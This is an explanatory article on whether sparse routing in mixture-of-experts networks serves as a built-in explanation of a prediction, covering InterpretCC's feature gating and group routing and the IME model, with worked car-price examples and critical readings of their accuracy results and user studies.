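# Sparse routing among subnetworks as a built-in explanation, and why a few subnetworks do most of the work

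## What is sparse routing, and what counts as a built-in explanation?

A neural network computes its predictions with a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and an ordinary network uses all of them for every prediction. A network with sparse routing contains several separate parts, called subnetworks, and runs only a few of them for any given input. Another component, the router, calculates from the input which subnetworks to run and how much weight to give each one's output. The route for an input consists of the subnetworks that run and their weights. Many papers call a subnetwork an "expert" or a "module" and the router a "gate", and the best-known family of these models is called mixture of experts.

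Most engineers who build these networks want to save computation. But the route also records what the network did with an input, and in a small model that record is short enough to read. Some researchers therefore treat it as an explanation of the prediction. Whether it counts as one depends a good deal on how the routing works.

### From scores to an output

In the general form that Scardapane, Baiocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional computation in neural networks*, give for a mixture of experts, the output is a weighted sum:

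y = g₁(x) f₁(x) + g₂(x) f₂(x) + … + gₙ(x) fₙ(x)

Here x is the input, fᵢ(x) is the output of subnetwork i, and gᵢ(x) is its gate weight, the number by which the router multiplies that output. When a gate weight is exactly zero, its term drops out, so the network can skip that subnetwork.

The router is often very simple. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017), it multiplies the input by a matrix of trained numbers to produce one score per subnetwork. Scores can be negative or large, so a function called softmax converts them into positive weights that sum to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total.

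An invented model with four subnetworks estimates the price of a used car in thousands of dollars. For one car, the router produces the scores 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0. Their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718, 1.105 and 0.368, which sum to 11.580. Dividing each by this sum gives the softmax weights in the table. The last two columns show what each subnetwork adds to the estimate when all four run and when only the two with the highest scores run.

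| Subnetwork | Score | Softmax weight | Weight with top two only | Output | Added, all four | Added, top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 10 | 6.4 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 4 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 | 20 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0.03 | 0 | 50 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 10.8 | 8.4 |

Running all four subnetworks is soft routing, in which every subnetwork gets some weight, however small. This saves no computation, and the weights don't reliably show a reader which subnetworks contributed most. Subnetwork 4 has a weight of only 3 percent, yet it adds more to the estimate than subnetwork 2 does at 23 percent, because its output is so much larger. Ignoring subnetwork 4 because it has the smallest weight would remove about 15 percent of the estimate. Scardapane and colleagues describe some newer soft designs that blend the subnetworks'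 parameters into a single subnetwork before running it, so none of the original subnetworks has its own output.

Hard routing sets most of the weights to exactly zero. The usual method is top-k selection, which keeps the k highest scores and discards the rest; in the example, k is 2. Shazeer and colleagues select first and then apply softmax to the remaining scores, so the weights are 0.73 and 0.27 instead of 0.64 and 0.23. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (Fedus, Dean and Zoph, 2022) describes a version that applies softmax to all the scores and then selects, without rescaling the weights. That would give 6.4 plus 0.9, an estimate of 7.3 instead of 8.4. Both versions pick the same two subnetworks, but anyone comparing gate weights between two models needs to know which version each model uses.

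Thresholding is the other common way to get zeros. A subnetwork runs if its weight exceeds a fixed value, so the number of active subnetworks can vary with the input. For this car, a threshold of 0.2 on the softmax weights would keep subnetworks 1 and 2, and a threshold of 0.5 would keep only the first. Scardapane and colleagues describe a related method for networks that can stop early, after any of several layers. The gates stay soft during training, and afterwards a threshold of 0.5 turns each gate into a yes or a no.

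Hard routing could send two nearly identical cars to different subnetworks and give them quite different prices, which matters for explanation. If subnetwork 3 scored 1.01 instead of 0.99, it would displace subnetwork 2, and the estimate would jump from 8.4 to 12.7. Shazeer and colleagues call such discontinuities "theoretically scary" but report that they had not seen them cause trouble in practice. However, they were judging the quality of a language model, and the discontinuities might be more of a problem for a person who asks why two similar cases came out differently.

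A choice that flips between 0 and 1 is also awkward to train. Training nudges each parameter in the direction that reduces the error, but a small nudge to the score usually leaves the choice unchanged, so there is no direction to follow. Top-k routing gets around this by multiplying the output of each chosen subnetwork by its gate weight. The choice remains abrupt, but the weight varies smoothly, and the router learns through it. The gate weight therefore began as a training device as much as a measure of importance, and it can differ from a subnetwork's share of the output. Subnetwork 1 has a gate weight of 0.73 but contributes 87 percent of the 8.4.

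### Where the design came from

The first mixtures of experts were meant to make networks learn faster and do better on new cases, not yet to save computation by running fewer subnetworks. When a single network learns several subtasks, the adjustments for one tend to interfere with what it has learned about another. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) proposed dividing the training cases among separate networks. It tested mixtures of four or eight experts on telling four vowels apart in recordings of 75 speakers. Each expert was so simple that it could draw only a straight boundary between classes. The mixtures classified 90 percent of the test cases correctly, the same as ordinary networks of similar size, but needed about half as many passes through the training data. Different experts came to handle different pairs of vowels. The routing was soft,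 since the final answer averaged over all the experts, although training pushed toward one expert per case.

Two decades later, the motive became saving computation. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, studied how to train gates that switch off large chunks of a network, so that a much bigger model could run with the same amount of computation. This is called conditional computation. It requires hard routing, and they stress that the gates must output exactly zero most of the time, because a part of the network weighted by 0.001 takes as much computation as one weighted by 0.9.

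Shazeer and colleagues made the idea work at scale in 2017 by placing a layer of up to thousands of experts inside a language model. In one comparison, each model ran four experts at a time. The version with 4,096 experts had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word) 24 percent lower than models that did the same amount of computation without the extra capacity. They also noted that routers tend to use a few experts more than the rest, which had also happened in the 1991 mixtures.

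Large language models have since adopted this design, with experts built into many layers of a Transformer, their standard architecture. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026), a survey that draws on developers' technical reports, reports that the 2026 model LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters and activates 33 to 56 billion of them, or 2 to 3.5 percent, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Nobody in this line of work chose the subnetworks or trained the router so that a person could understand the result.

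### One choice per input or one per token

The used-car model uses per-example routing, choosing two of its four subnetworks once for the whole input. Its record therefore has two entries, and a user could get to know all six possible pairs. Fedus and colleagues mention translation models that also work this way, routing an entire sentence according to the languages involved.

Per-token routing is the norm in today's mixture-of-experts language models. Each token gets its own choice of subnetworks, and it gets a new one at every layer that contains experts. The length of the record is then

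number of tokens × number of routed layers × k

For the 2017 model, with one routed layer and four active experts, a sentence of 20 tokens produces 80 entries. Modern models produce far more. Li lists Kimi K2, a language model from 2025, as choosing 8 of 384 experts for each token in a layer. If such a model had 60 routed layers (a round number for illustration), a text of 1,000 tokens would produce 480,000 entries, each with a gate weight. The number of possible combinations also grows. There are more than ten million billion ways to choose 8 experts from 384, too many for a user to memorize.

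The entries also can't be combined in any simple way. Expert 5 in one layer normally has no connection with expert 5 in the next, because each layer has its own set of experts. The router in a late layer works on a representation that all the earlier layers have transformed, so its choice depends on what the earlier experts did. A per-example route comes close to showing which parts of the model handled a case, but a per-token record is more like a complete log from which someone still has to work that out.

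Shazeer and colleagues write that their gating network picks experts "for each example", but their layer runs once for every position in the text, so their "example" is a token in the terms above.

### Built-in explanations and faithfulness

People who want to know why a model made a prediction usually apply a separate method to the trained model. The method might blank out parts of the input and record how the prediction changes, or fit a simple formula that imitates the model on inputs close to the one being explained. This gives an after-the-fact explanation, which is an estimate because the simple formula can match the model's answers but compute them differently.

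A built-in explanation, which many authors call intrinsic, comes from the model's own computation. The route qualifies because the model uses it to produce the estimate. For the car above, the model used the entries "subnetwork 1 at 0.73, subnetwork 2 at 0.27" to compute its estimate of 8.4, so there is no second model that could have got them wrong.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what produced the prediction. It doesn't depend on whether the explanation convinces anyone. An explanation that cites the car's high mileage might satisfy every buyer and still be unfaithful if the model relied on the paint color.

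Under hard routing, the route is faithful by construction about which subnetworks did not contribute. Subnetworks 3 and 4 contributed nothing to this estimate, and deleting both, along with their scores, would leave it unchanged. But a built-in explanation can be correct and still tell a reader very little. The route doesn't show which features of the car led the router to its scores, or what subnetwork 1 did with the input. The experts in the language models of Shazeer and colleagues had about a million parameters each, so an entry in the record may refer to a million numbers that nobody has interpreted.

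The best-known statement of how routing could make large models easier to interpret is in the review by Fedus and colleagues. They write that with sparse experts, instead of making sense of possibly trillions of numbers, one can "read off a small discrete set of integers" that identify where the input went. This is accurate for one token at one layer, but over a whole text the set is no longer small, as the count above shows. The integers are also only labels, so to give "expert 34" a meaning, researchers collect the tokens that the router sent to it and look for what they have in common.

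In their review, Fedus and colleagues point out a weakness in that procedure. By the time a token reaches an expert, its internal representation has absorbed information from the words around it through the Transformer's self-attention mechanism, but the researcher's list contains only the token. An expert that seems to handle the article "a" may be responding to some property of the phrases in which "a" occurs, which a researcher couldn't see from a list of identical "a"s. Fedus and colleagues conclude that these methods may miss subtler forms of specialization and that more careful work is needed.

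Scardapane and colleagues are more optimistic, saying that plots of routing decisions "almost always provide valuable insights". They add that the field lacks principled benchmarks for analyzing such plots, which makes "almost always" hard to check. The hidden-context problem is milder in a per-example model whose router works directly on the raw input, because a person reading the route can see exactly the data the router used to compute its scores.

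## What if each subnetwork sees only one named group of features?

In a mixture-of-experts language model, researchers can only work out what an expert does after training, by collecting the tokens that the router sent to it. A designer can instead decide what each subnetwork will represent before training by restricting its input. If one subnetwork in the used-car model receives only the car's age and mileage, the designer can label it "wear", because whatever it learns can only be about those two features.

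Swamy, Montariol and colleagues (2025) built a family of models this way in *Intrinsic User-Centric Interpretability through Global Mixture of Experts* and called it InterpretCC ("interpretable conditional computation"). They wanted explanations that a teacher or doctor could act on. For example, a teacher might learn that the model predicted a student would pass using only how regularly the student works and watches the videos. The model routes each example separately, so each prediction comes with one short list of what the model used. InterpretCC has two designs, feature gating and group routing.

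### Masking single features

A feature is one item of input, such as a car's mileage or a word in a news article. In feature gating, a network called the discriminator takes in all the features and scores each one. A mask then removes the features with low scores, and a second network makes the prediction from the rest:

y = f(M(x))

Here M(x) is the input after masking and f is the second network. The explanation is the list of features that passed the mask, and f can be arbitrarily complicated. The length of the list varies with the input, so a simple case may need two features and a harder one may need ten.

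Nothing described so far stops the discriminator from letting every feature through. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (Swamy, 2025), a doctoral thesis with a chapter on InterpretCC, describes a training penalty that grows with the sum of the mask values. Letting a feature through then lowers the total loss only if it reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty.

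### The Gumbel-softmax trick

The yes-or-no gates in the mask are as hard to train as the abrupt choices in top-k routing. InterpretCC uses the Gumbel-softmax trick (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2017), which replaces each abrupt choice with a smooth, partly random one during training.

Suppose the discriminator gives the mileage a score of a. The sigmoid function, σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ), turns this score into the probability that the gate opens, which is about 0.73 for a score of 1. One way to draw a yes or a no with that probability is to add random noise to the score and check whether the sum is above zero. The noise is g₁ − g₂, where g₁ and g₂ are two random numbers from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve.

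The check is still abrupt, so the trick replaces it with a second sigmoid:

m = σ((a + g₁ − g₂) / τ)

The result m is the mask value for the mileage. It lies between 0 and 1 and changes smoothly with a, so training can adjust the discriminator. The temperature τ sets how close m comes to 0 or 1. If the noise is −0.7, the sum is 0.3, and m is 0.95 at τ = 0.1, 0.57 at τ = 1 and 0.51 at τ = 10. To choose among several groups, the method draws one random number per group and uses a softmax instead of the sigmoid.

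A feature counts as active if m exceeds a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, the mileage would pass at a temperature of 0.1 and fail at the other two. At a temperature of 10, the score plus noise would have to reach about 8.5 to pass, so engineers need to tune the temperature and threshold together. Swamy and colleagues found that a temperature of 10 with a threshold of about 0.7 to 0.8 gave good, fairly stable results on their education and medical data. Other settings were much less stable. With a temperature of 1 and a threshold of 0.5, Swamy's thesis reports a standard deviation of 18 percentage points in the accuracy of feature gating.

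The noise is added only during training. The thesis also states that the same input always produces the same explanation, which would be impossible if the finished model drew new random numbers for each prediction.

### From single features to groups

Group routing applies the same gating to whole groups of features. Each group has its own subnetwork, which makes the model a mixture of experts:

y = G₁(x) f₁(x₁) + G₂(x) f₂(x₂) + … + G_K(x) f_K(x_K)

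This is the earlier weighted sum, with a gate weight Gᵢ(x) and a subnetwork fᵢ for each of the K groups, except that fᵢ receives only xᵢ, the features in group i. The discriminator, which acts as the router, still receives all the features.

A used-car model might have three groups: wear (age and mileage), equipment (engine size and number of seats) and appearance (paint color). If the gate weights for one car are 0.7, 0.3 and 0, the explanation is that the model used wear with a weight of 0.7 and equipment with a weight of 0.3, and did not use appearance. The paint color still reaches the discriminator and could affect the weights, although Swamy and colleagues regard such explanations as guaranteed to be faithful.

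The explanation also doesn't include why the discriminator picked wear. The researchers left this out on purpose, because they think users want to know which groups the model used and how much each one counted, and would find the reasons for the selection harder to act on. Swamy's thesis sketches an alternative that replaces the discriminator with decision trees, which are short chains of yes-or-no questions. A user could then read that the model picked wear because the mileage was above a certain value. The explanation would be longer, and the model might be less accurate.

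According to Swamy and colleagues, the masks are soft during training, so every subnetwork can learn from every input. In use, the masks become hard, and any group below the threshold drops out. This switch can change predictions, as dropping the two smallest weights did in the earlier used-car example. The thesis describes an alternative, the straight-through estimator, which avoids most of this mismatch. The model computes its training predictions with hard masks and uses the soft values only to adjust its parameters.

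The threshold also limits how long an explanation can be. If the gate weights come from a softmax, they sum to 1, so a threshold above 0.5 lets at most one group through. The researchers tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.7 when they tuned their models. They also tested a version that always picks the two highest-scoring groups.

### What a user has to supply

Feature gating only requires features that mean something to a person. Group routing also requires someone to assign every feature to a group. Swamy's thesis recommends grouping features together if learning that they matter would lead the user to take the same action. Each feature should go into only one group, so that the list of active groups clearly shows which features the model used. If a feature seems to fit in two groups, the user can give it its own subnetwork or merge the groups.

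For text, the researchers borrowed the ten main classes of the Dewey Decimal system, which libraries use to shelve books:

- computer science, information and general works
- philosophy and psychology
- religion
- social sciences
- language
- pure science
- technology
- arts and recreation
- literature
- history and geography

The language model SentenceBERT converts each word into a list of numbers, and the word goes to the class with the most similar subtopic. "School", for example, is closest to "education", which belongs to the social sciences. Since this step handles each word separately, "stars" would go to the same class in an article about astronomy and in one about film actors.

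The other main application used 45 weekly measures of students' clicks, viewing and quiz attempts to predict whether they would pass an online course. The researchers grouped these measures in three ways. One grouping follows learning behaviors from education research: effort, consistency, regularity, proactivity, control and assessment. Proactivity, for instance, combines how far ahead of schedule a student watches videos with how long they wait before watching new ones. A second grouping sorts the measures by the research paper that proposed them. Swamy and colleagues count ten such papers in their main text, while the thesis lists four.

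For the third grouping, they asked the language model GPT-4 to act as a learning scientist and sort the measures into named groups. It produced six, including "study patterns" and "video engagement". "Interaction patterns" contains 22 measures, about half of the total, while "assessment behavior" contains two. An explanation that names "interaction patterns" therefore narrows down the relevant measures much less than one that names "assessment behavior".

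The researchers also used a breast cancer dataset with 30 measurements per patient. They describe these as ten from each of three cell nuclei, and they gave each nucleus its own subnetwork. An automatic rule formed the groups for an artificial dataset whose features have no meaning.

### A news item about a meteor shower

*InterpretCC* (Swamy, Montariol and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, shows how group routing handles a short news article. The article reports that astronomers expect the 2004 Perseid meteor shower to be one of the best in years. The model must classify it as world, sports, business or science and technology.

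First, every word goes to one of the ten Dewey classes. "Stars", "meteor" and "SPACE" go to pure science. The discriminator then uses the whole article to calculate a gate weight for each class, and pure science gets 50 percent. The pure science subnetwork, a small language model called DistilBERT trained further for this task, receives only the science words. The other active subnetworks receive only the words in their own classes. The weighted sum of all the outputs gives the correct answer, science and technology.

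A reader can check this explanation quickly. The words make sense as evidence, and so does the class. However, the reader can't see how DistilBERT got from three words to a class. Half of the weight also went to other classes.

The second example in the paper is harder to interpret. The model correctly classifies an article as business, with high weights for technology and arts. Neither name suggests business, and the list has no Dewey class called business. The language class is also active. The researchers suspect that it receives words not closely related to any Dewey topic. If so, its label is misleading, because a user would expect an article about language. Fixing a subnetwork's input in advance guarantees a meaningful label only if the features are sorted well, and here an automatic method sorted them one word at a time.

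### Accuracy, and what a weak grouping costs

Swamy and colleagues compared both designs with ordinary networks on eight datasets. The table shows average accuracy in percent ± standard deviation over three training runs with different random seeds. For the four online courses, it shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy for students who passed and the accuracy for students who failed, so always predicting the more common outcome would score 50 percent. The course sizes come from the 2024 version.

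| Dataset | Cases | Ordinary network | Feature gating | Group routing, threshold | Group routing, top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course: signal processing | 4,012 | 82.81 ± 2.61 | 90.75 ± 0.01 | 84.90 ± 7.59 | 83.08 ± 1.10 |
| Course: geomatics | 452 | 72.96 ± 1.59 | 71.92 ± 0.01 | 81.58 ± 0.57 | 80.44 ± 3.19 |
| Course: household water | 2,438 | 73.93 ± 3.76 | 82.89 ± 0.04 | 78.34 ± 0.95 | 72.59 ± 2.84 |
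| Course: African cities | 5,643 | 74.90 ± 5.28 | 77.80 ± 0.01 | 72.08 ± 3.71 | 71.43 ± 1.11 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 89.70 ± 1.05 | 78.19 ± 3.54 | 94.85 ± 1.25 | 84.66 ± 3.02 |
| News | 39,000 | 89.93 ± 3.32 | 85.72 ± 5.31 | 90.35 ± 1.07 | 87.25 ± 2.48 |
| Film reviews | 11,855 | 91.12 ± 2.03 | 88.21 ± 3.41 | 91.75 ± 1.86 | 92.98 ± 0.88 |
| Artificial data | 5,000 | 86.67 ± 0.31 | 89.51 ± 0.51 | 89.47 ± 2.89 | 90.83 ± 1.93 |

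The researchers conclude that InterpretCC matches or beats the ordinary network in 15 of 16 comparisons, all except feature gating on breast cancer. They count two results as matching if their 95 percent confidence intervals overlap, which is easy to meet with only three runs. Such an interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the average. For group routing on the signal processing course, it would run from 66 percent to beyond 100 percent, and almost any result would overlap with that. The table shows no sign of a large general loss of accuracy, but it can't show that the models are equally good.

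Group routing was significantly better than the ordinary network on the two smallest datasets, geomatics and breast cancer. The researchers held back a tenth of each dataset for testing, or about 45 students and 57 patients, so the gains amount to roughly four students and three patients. Swamy's thesis reports that a random forest, an older method that averages the answers of many decision trees, reached 92.98 ± 4.70 percent on the cancer data, so the ordinary network may have been a rather weak baseline there.

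The spreads of 0.01 for feature gating are far smaller than the others in the table. They might be fractions instead of percentages, in which case 0.01 would mean one percentage point.

The results look better against other models with built-in explanations. The two main comparisons were with a neural additive model (NAM), which has a small network for each feature and adds up their outputs, and a self-explaining neural network (SENN), which learns its own concepts from the data. Feature gating beat NAM by an average of 3.3 points over six datasets, although it fell about 10 points behind on breast cancer. Group routing beat the concept version of SENN by 5.6 points. Neither NAM nor SENN ever did significantly better than the ordinary network.

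For the courses, the group routing column shows the best of the three groupings for each course. This makes the method look better than it would in practice, because a user would have to choose a grouping before seeing the test results. Averaged over all four courses, the ordinary network scored 76.7 percent, grouping by source paper 75.6, grouping by learning behavior 77.6 and GPT-4's grouping 78.1. These differences are smaller than the typical spread between runs. At least on these courses, GPT-4's grouping seems to work about as well as those based on education research.

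How the features are grouped can matter a lot within a single course. On the geomatics course, grouping by learning behavior scored 81.6 percent, while grouping by source paper scored 69.6 percent, below the ordinary network. On the household water course, grouping by source paper did better, scoring 78.3 percent compared with 72.3 percent for learning behavior.

One weak group does little harm if the router can leave it out. The larger risk is that a grouping separates features that are informative only in combination. If a car's age and mileage were in different groups, no subnetwork could calculate the miles driven per year, and adding up the subnetworks' outputs wouldn't fully make up for it. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that groups with little signal can reduce accuracy. They accept this because they think an accurate prediction isn't worthwhile in practice without a useful explanation.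 That tradeoff is easier to accept for advice to online students than for a cancer diagnosis.

### How much of the input the model uses

On the course data, feature gating used only about 10 percent of the 45 measures for each student, or four to five. On breast cancer it used 39.7 percent, about 12 of 30 measurements, and was still more than 11 points less accurate than the ordinary network. The researchers take this loss of accuracy as a sign that the task needs more of the features. News articles averaged 35 words, and the model used a small share of them. Film reviews averaged seven words, and the model used 59.8 percent of them, but that is still only about four words.

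The length of an explanation also depends on how much data the model has. In a separate analysis in Swamy's thesis, of the signal processing course with 97 features, a model with a fairly strong penalty used an average of 2.2 features per student after four weeks of the course. After six weeks, with the same penalty, it used 31.4. Balanced accuracy rose from 75 to 92 percent, but the explanations became too long to take in quickly.

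With group routing, the explanation can't be longer than the list of groups. The router still used some groups far more often than others.

### Do the subnetworks specialize?

Giving each subnetwork its own features doesn't necessarily make it better at some cases than at others. If the "wear" subnetwork predicted prices equally well for all cars, it would hardly matter which cars the router chose it for.

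Swamy's thesis tests this on three datasets. It compares each subnetwork's accuracy on the cases the router sent to it with its accuracy on the cases the router sent elsewhere. The subnetworks were more accurate on their own cases by 22.9 percent (± 7.6) on the signal processing course, 23.6 percent (± 7.9) on film reviews and 11.9 percent (± 5.6) on breast cancer. In all three datasets, every subnetwork did best on the data meant for it.

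This is good evidence that the routing isn't arbitrary, but the test doesn't separate two possible reasons for the difference. A subnetwork may have become better at the cases where its gate weight is high, because those cases have more influence on its training. Or the router may have learned to detect when a group of features is informative. A film review full of words about religion gives the religion subnetwork more relevant input than a review with none, even if that subnetwork has no special skill. Either would be an acceptable reason for a user to trust the choice of groups, but only the first means that the subnetwork has learned a specialized skill.

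### What teachers thought of the explanations

Swamy and colleagues also asked 56 teachers, recruited online, to compare explanations from four models: NAM, SENN, feature gating and group routing by learning behavior. The teachers looked at predictions for four students in the signal processing course and rated every explanation from 1 to 5 on five criteria. The overall score weights each criterion by how important the teachers considered it.

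| Criterion | NAM | SENN | Group routing | Feature gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 3.25 | 3.30 | 3.53 | 3.88 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.28 | 3.64 | 3.36 | 3.78 |
| Actionability | 3.08 | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.77 |
| Completeness | 3.18 | 3.76 | 3.10 | 3.67 |
| Conciseness | 3.13 | 2.82 | 3.72 | 3.68 |
| Overall | 3.20 | 3.38 | 3.41 | 3.78 |

Feature gating clearly did best. It scored significantly higher than NAM and SENN on everything except completeness, where SENN was slightly ahead. Group routing came first for conciseness but last for completeness, and it was behind SENN on trustworthiness. Its overall lead over SENN was 0.03 points, which is negligible given that individual ratings typically varied by about a point.

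The explanations suggest why. In one example from Swamy's thesis, group routing predicted that a student would fail and gave a single group, proactivity, as the explanation. For the same prediction, feature gating gave two specific measures, the student's speed between quiz attempts and the total time spent on problems. A teacher can do more with the second explanation. SENN presented five numbered concepts without names, spread over 180 weekly measurements, and the teachers still rated it the most complete. The group routing explanation listed every group the model used, but the teachers were rating whether it had enough detail to understand the prediction, and they apparently found one word with a definition insufficient.

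The researchers acknowledge that the presentation could also have influenced the ratings. They had to simplify the output of NAM and SENN heavily for readers without technical training. For group routing, they drew a graph of the student's proactivity over time by averaging the measures in the group. The model didn't compute this average, which they added for the teachers, so this part of the explanation was not built in.

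The researchers didn't tell the teachers whether the predictions were correct, to avoid influencing their judgment. The trustworthiness ratings therefore reflect how convincing the explanations seemed. The study didn't test whether the explanations would help a teacher notice a wrong prediction.

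## What if each subnetwork is simple enough to read?

Group routing shows a reader which words went into the pure science subnetwork, but not how DistilBERT used them to choose a class. A designer can make that step visible by making every subnetwork a model that a person can read in full, such as a linear formula or a short decision tree. The router sends each input to one of these subnetworks, and the formula or tree that produced the answer is the explanation.

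In *Interpretable Mixture of Experts* (2022), Ismail, Arik and colleagues introduced IME, a family of such models for tables and time series. They assume that a simple model can fit a small part of a complicated dataset even when it can't fit the whole.

### A condition and a formula

An invented model with two linear experts could estimate the price of a used car, in thousands of dollars, like this (age is in years and miles are in tens of thousands):

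- if age + miles > 15, then price = 4 − 0.2 × miles
- otherwise, price = 25 − 1.5 × age − 0.5 × miles

For a six-year-old car with 50,000 miles, the sum is 6 + 5 = 11, so the second formula applies and the estimate is 25 − 9 − 2.5 = 13.5. Programmers call this structure a switch statement, a list of conditions with one action for each. Here the router provides the conditions. A linear router scores each expert with a weighted sum of the features, so a single inequality decides between two experts.

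Each formula holds only on its own side of the condition. At 50,000 miles, the second formula takes 1,500 dollars off for each year of age. But when the car goes from ten years old to eleven, the other formula applies, and the estimate drops from 7,500 dollars to 3,000. Someone who read only the second formula would expect 6,000.

Ismail and colleagues print a small model of this kind that IME learned from electricity consumption data. It has two experts and three past readings, x₁, x₂ and x₃, taken one, two and three steps back. The router also receives e₁ and e₂, the recent errors of the two experts. Subtracting one router score from the other gives the whole model:

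- if 0.82x₃ − 0.08x₂ − 0.02x₁ + 0.15e₁ − 0.11e₂ > 0, then forecast = 1.17x₃ − 0.29x₂ − 0.049x₁
- otherwise, forecast = 1.13x₃ − 0.23x₂ − 0.081x₁

The two formulas are nearly the same. If all three readings equal 1, they give 0.83 and 0.82, so it hardly matters which expert the router picks. The signs on the errors also look backwards, because a larger recent error by expert 1 makes the router more likely to choose expert 1 again. This may have little effect, but an engineer could notice it here in a minute and would struggle to find it inside a neural router.

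### Four versions

IME comes in four versions, depending on whether the router is readable and whether the model includes a black box (an ordinary neural network trained beforehand). The table shows what a user can read in each version.

| Router | Readable experts only | Readable experts plus a black box |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Every choice and every formula | Every choice, but a formula only when a readable expert makes the prediction |
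| Neural network | Every formula, but not the reasons for the choice | A formula only when a readable expert makes the prediction, and no reasons for the choice |

In the versions with a black box, the router first decides whether the input needs the black box and, if not, picks one of the readable experts. Ismail and colleagues separated these steps because making a trained black box compete directly with untrained experts biases the router toward the black box.

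### Training the experts and then the router

IME's routing is soft during training, but in use only the expert with the highest weight makes the prediction. Training only for an accurate average could therefore leave the individual experts inaccurate. For example, if a car is worth 10 and two equally weighted experts estimate 8 and 12, their average is correct, but whichever expert the router picks will be wrong by 2. To avoid this, IME uses a loss from the 1991 work on mixtures of experts that compares each expert's prediction with the correct answer separately.

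The total loss has several other terms, and the user sets how much each one counts:

- One term keeps every expert in use.
- A diversity term pushes the outputs of different experts apart, while keeping each expert's own output similar when noise is added to the input.
- For data ordered in time, a smoothness term discourages the router from switching experts between consecutive inputs.
- The router also makes its own prediction during training, and a further term penalizes its errors. The finished model doesn't use this prediction.
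- If there is a black box, a penalty grows with the share of inputs sent to it. Raising this penalty gives more inputs a readable explanation, usually at some cost in accuracy.

Training has two stages. The experts and the router first learn together until the loss stops improving. The experts are then frozen, and the router trains alone on the prediction loss to learn which expert is best. On retail data, skipping this second stage raised the error of a model with a neural router and linear experts from 671 to 760. With a linear router, skipping it made almost no difference. Dropping the smoothness term raised the neural version's error more, to 844.

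### Accuracy on store sales and other data

The retail task was to predict daily sales at 1,115 Rossmann stores from 30 features, including promotions, holidays and the number of customers. The IME models had 20 readable experts, which were either linear formulas or soft decision trees. A soft tree replaces each yes-or-no split with a gradual one, so training can adjust it in small steps. The errors below are root-mean-square errors, which count large misses more heavily.

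| Model | Cases with a readable expert | Error |
|---|---|---|
| One linear formula | 100% | 1,499 |
| One soft tree | 100% | 1,181 |
| Linear router, linear experts | 100% | 1,299 ± 97 |
| Linear router, soft trees | 100% | 821 ± 85 |
| Neural router, linear experts | 100% | 671 ± 94 |
| Neural router, soft trees | 100% | 548 ± 43 |
| Linear router, linear experts, black box | 18% | 453 ± 38 |
| Linear router, soft trees, black box | 40% | 487 ± 18 |
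| Neural router, linear experts, black box | 32% | 507 ± 12 |
| Neural router, soft trees, black box | 43% | 452 ± 14 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0% | 458 |

Ismail and colleagues conclude that about 40 percent of cases can go to readable experts with almost no loss of accuracy. Their best evidence is a model that sent 43 percent of cases to soft trees and had an error of 452, compared with 458 for the ordinary network. However, its router was a neural network, so nobody can see why it sent a case to a particular tree. With a linear router and 40 percent of cases going to readable experts, the error was about 6 percent higher than the ordinary network's.

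The fully readable model, with twenty linear experts and a linear router, did worse on this task than a single soft tree, and its error was nearly three times that of the ordinary network. Replacing only the router with a neural network roughly halved the error. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in choosing which formula to apply, and a neural router hides how that choice is made.

The fully readable version did much better elsewhere. On three classification tasks (customers leaving a telecom company, breast cancer and credit card fraud), it matched or beat a neural network while using only two or three linear experts. IME's AUC (area under the curve, where 1 is a perfect ranking of cases and 0.5 is guessing) was 0.860, 0.999 and 0.980, against the neural network's 0.851, 0.997 and 0.980. But a single regression formula reached 0.849, 0.995 and 0.975, so a mixture had little to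 add on these tasks. In predicting credit scores, the fully readable version did slightly worse than both a neural network and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. A version that included a black box beat both while sending only 0.2 percent of cases to the black box.

On forecasting tasks such as electricity use, temperature and the condition of power transformers, the fully readable version had or tied for the lowest error in 16 of 27 comparisons. A single linear formula also often beat the neural networks on these tasks, especially on the transformer data. Ismail and colleagues count 15 datasets in all, but their results tables name ten distinct ones, four of them in two versions.

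### What the user study measured

Ismail and colleagues also tested whether people could use the explanations. Fifteen participants worked through 77 examples from the retail data. For each example, they saw the store's features and two lists of feature weights. One list came from the linear expert that IME had chosen, and the other came from SHAP, a popular after-the-fact method, applied to an ordinary neural network. They had to say whether each model's forecast would rise, fall or stay the same if a feature changed, for instance if the number of customers became 800.

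They answered correctly 69 percent of the time with IME's explanations and 42 percent with SHAP's. Guessing would give about 33 percent. When asked which explanation they trusted more, they chose IME in 87 percent of cases, SHAP in 6.5 percent and neither in 6.5 percent.

The question suits linear experts unusually well because participants can read the answer from the sign of a weight. A positive weight means that the forecast rises with the feature. A SHAP value measures how far a feature moved this forecast away from a typical one, so a store with fewer customers than usual can have a negative SHAP value for customers even though more customers would raise the forecast. Yet participants were instructed to read a positive value in either list as "more of this feature, more sales", which probably explains some of the gap.

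The trust ratings also call for caution, because participants had no chance to notice that the IME model was less accurate than the neural network. The IME model in the study had a linear router and 20 linear experts, and its error in the table is about 1,299, against 458 for the neural network. The study only used examples that both models had predicted correctly.

### How many simple experts can a person follow?

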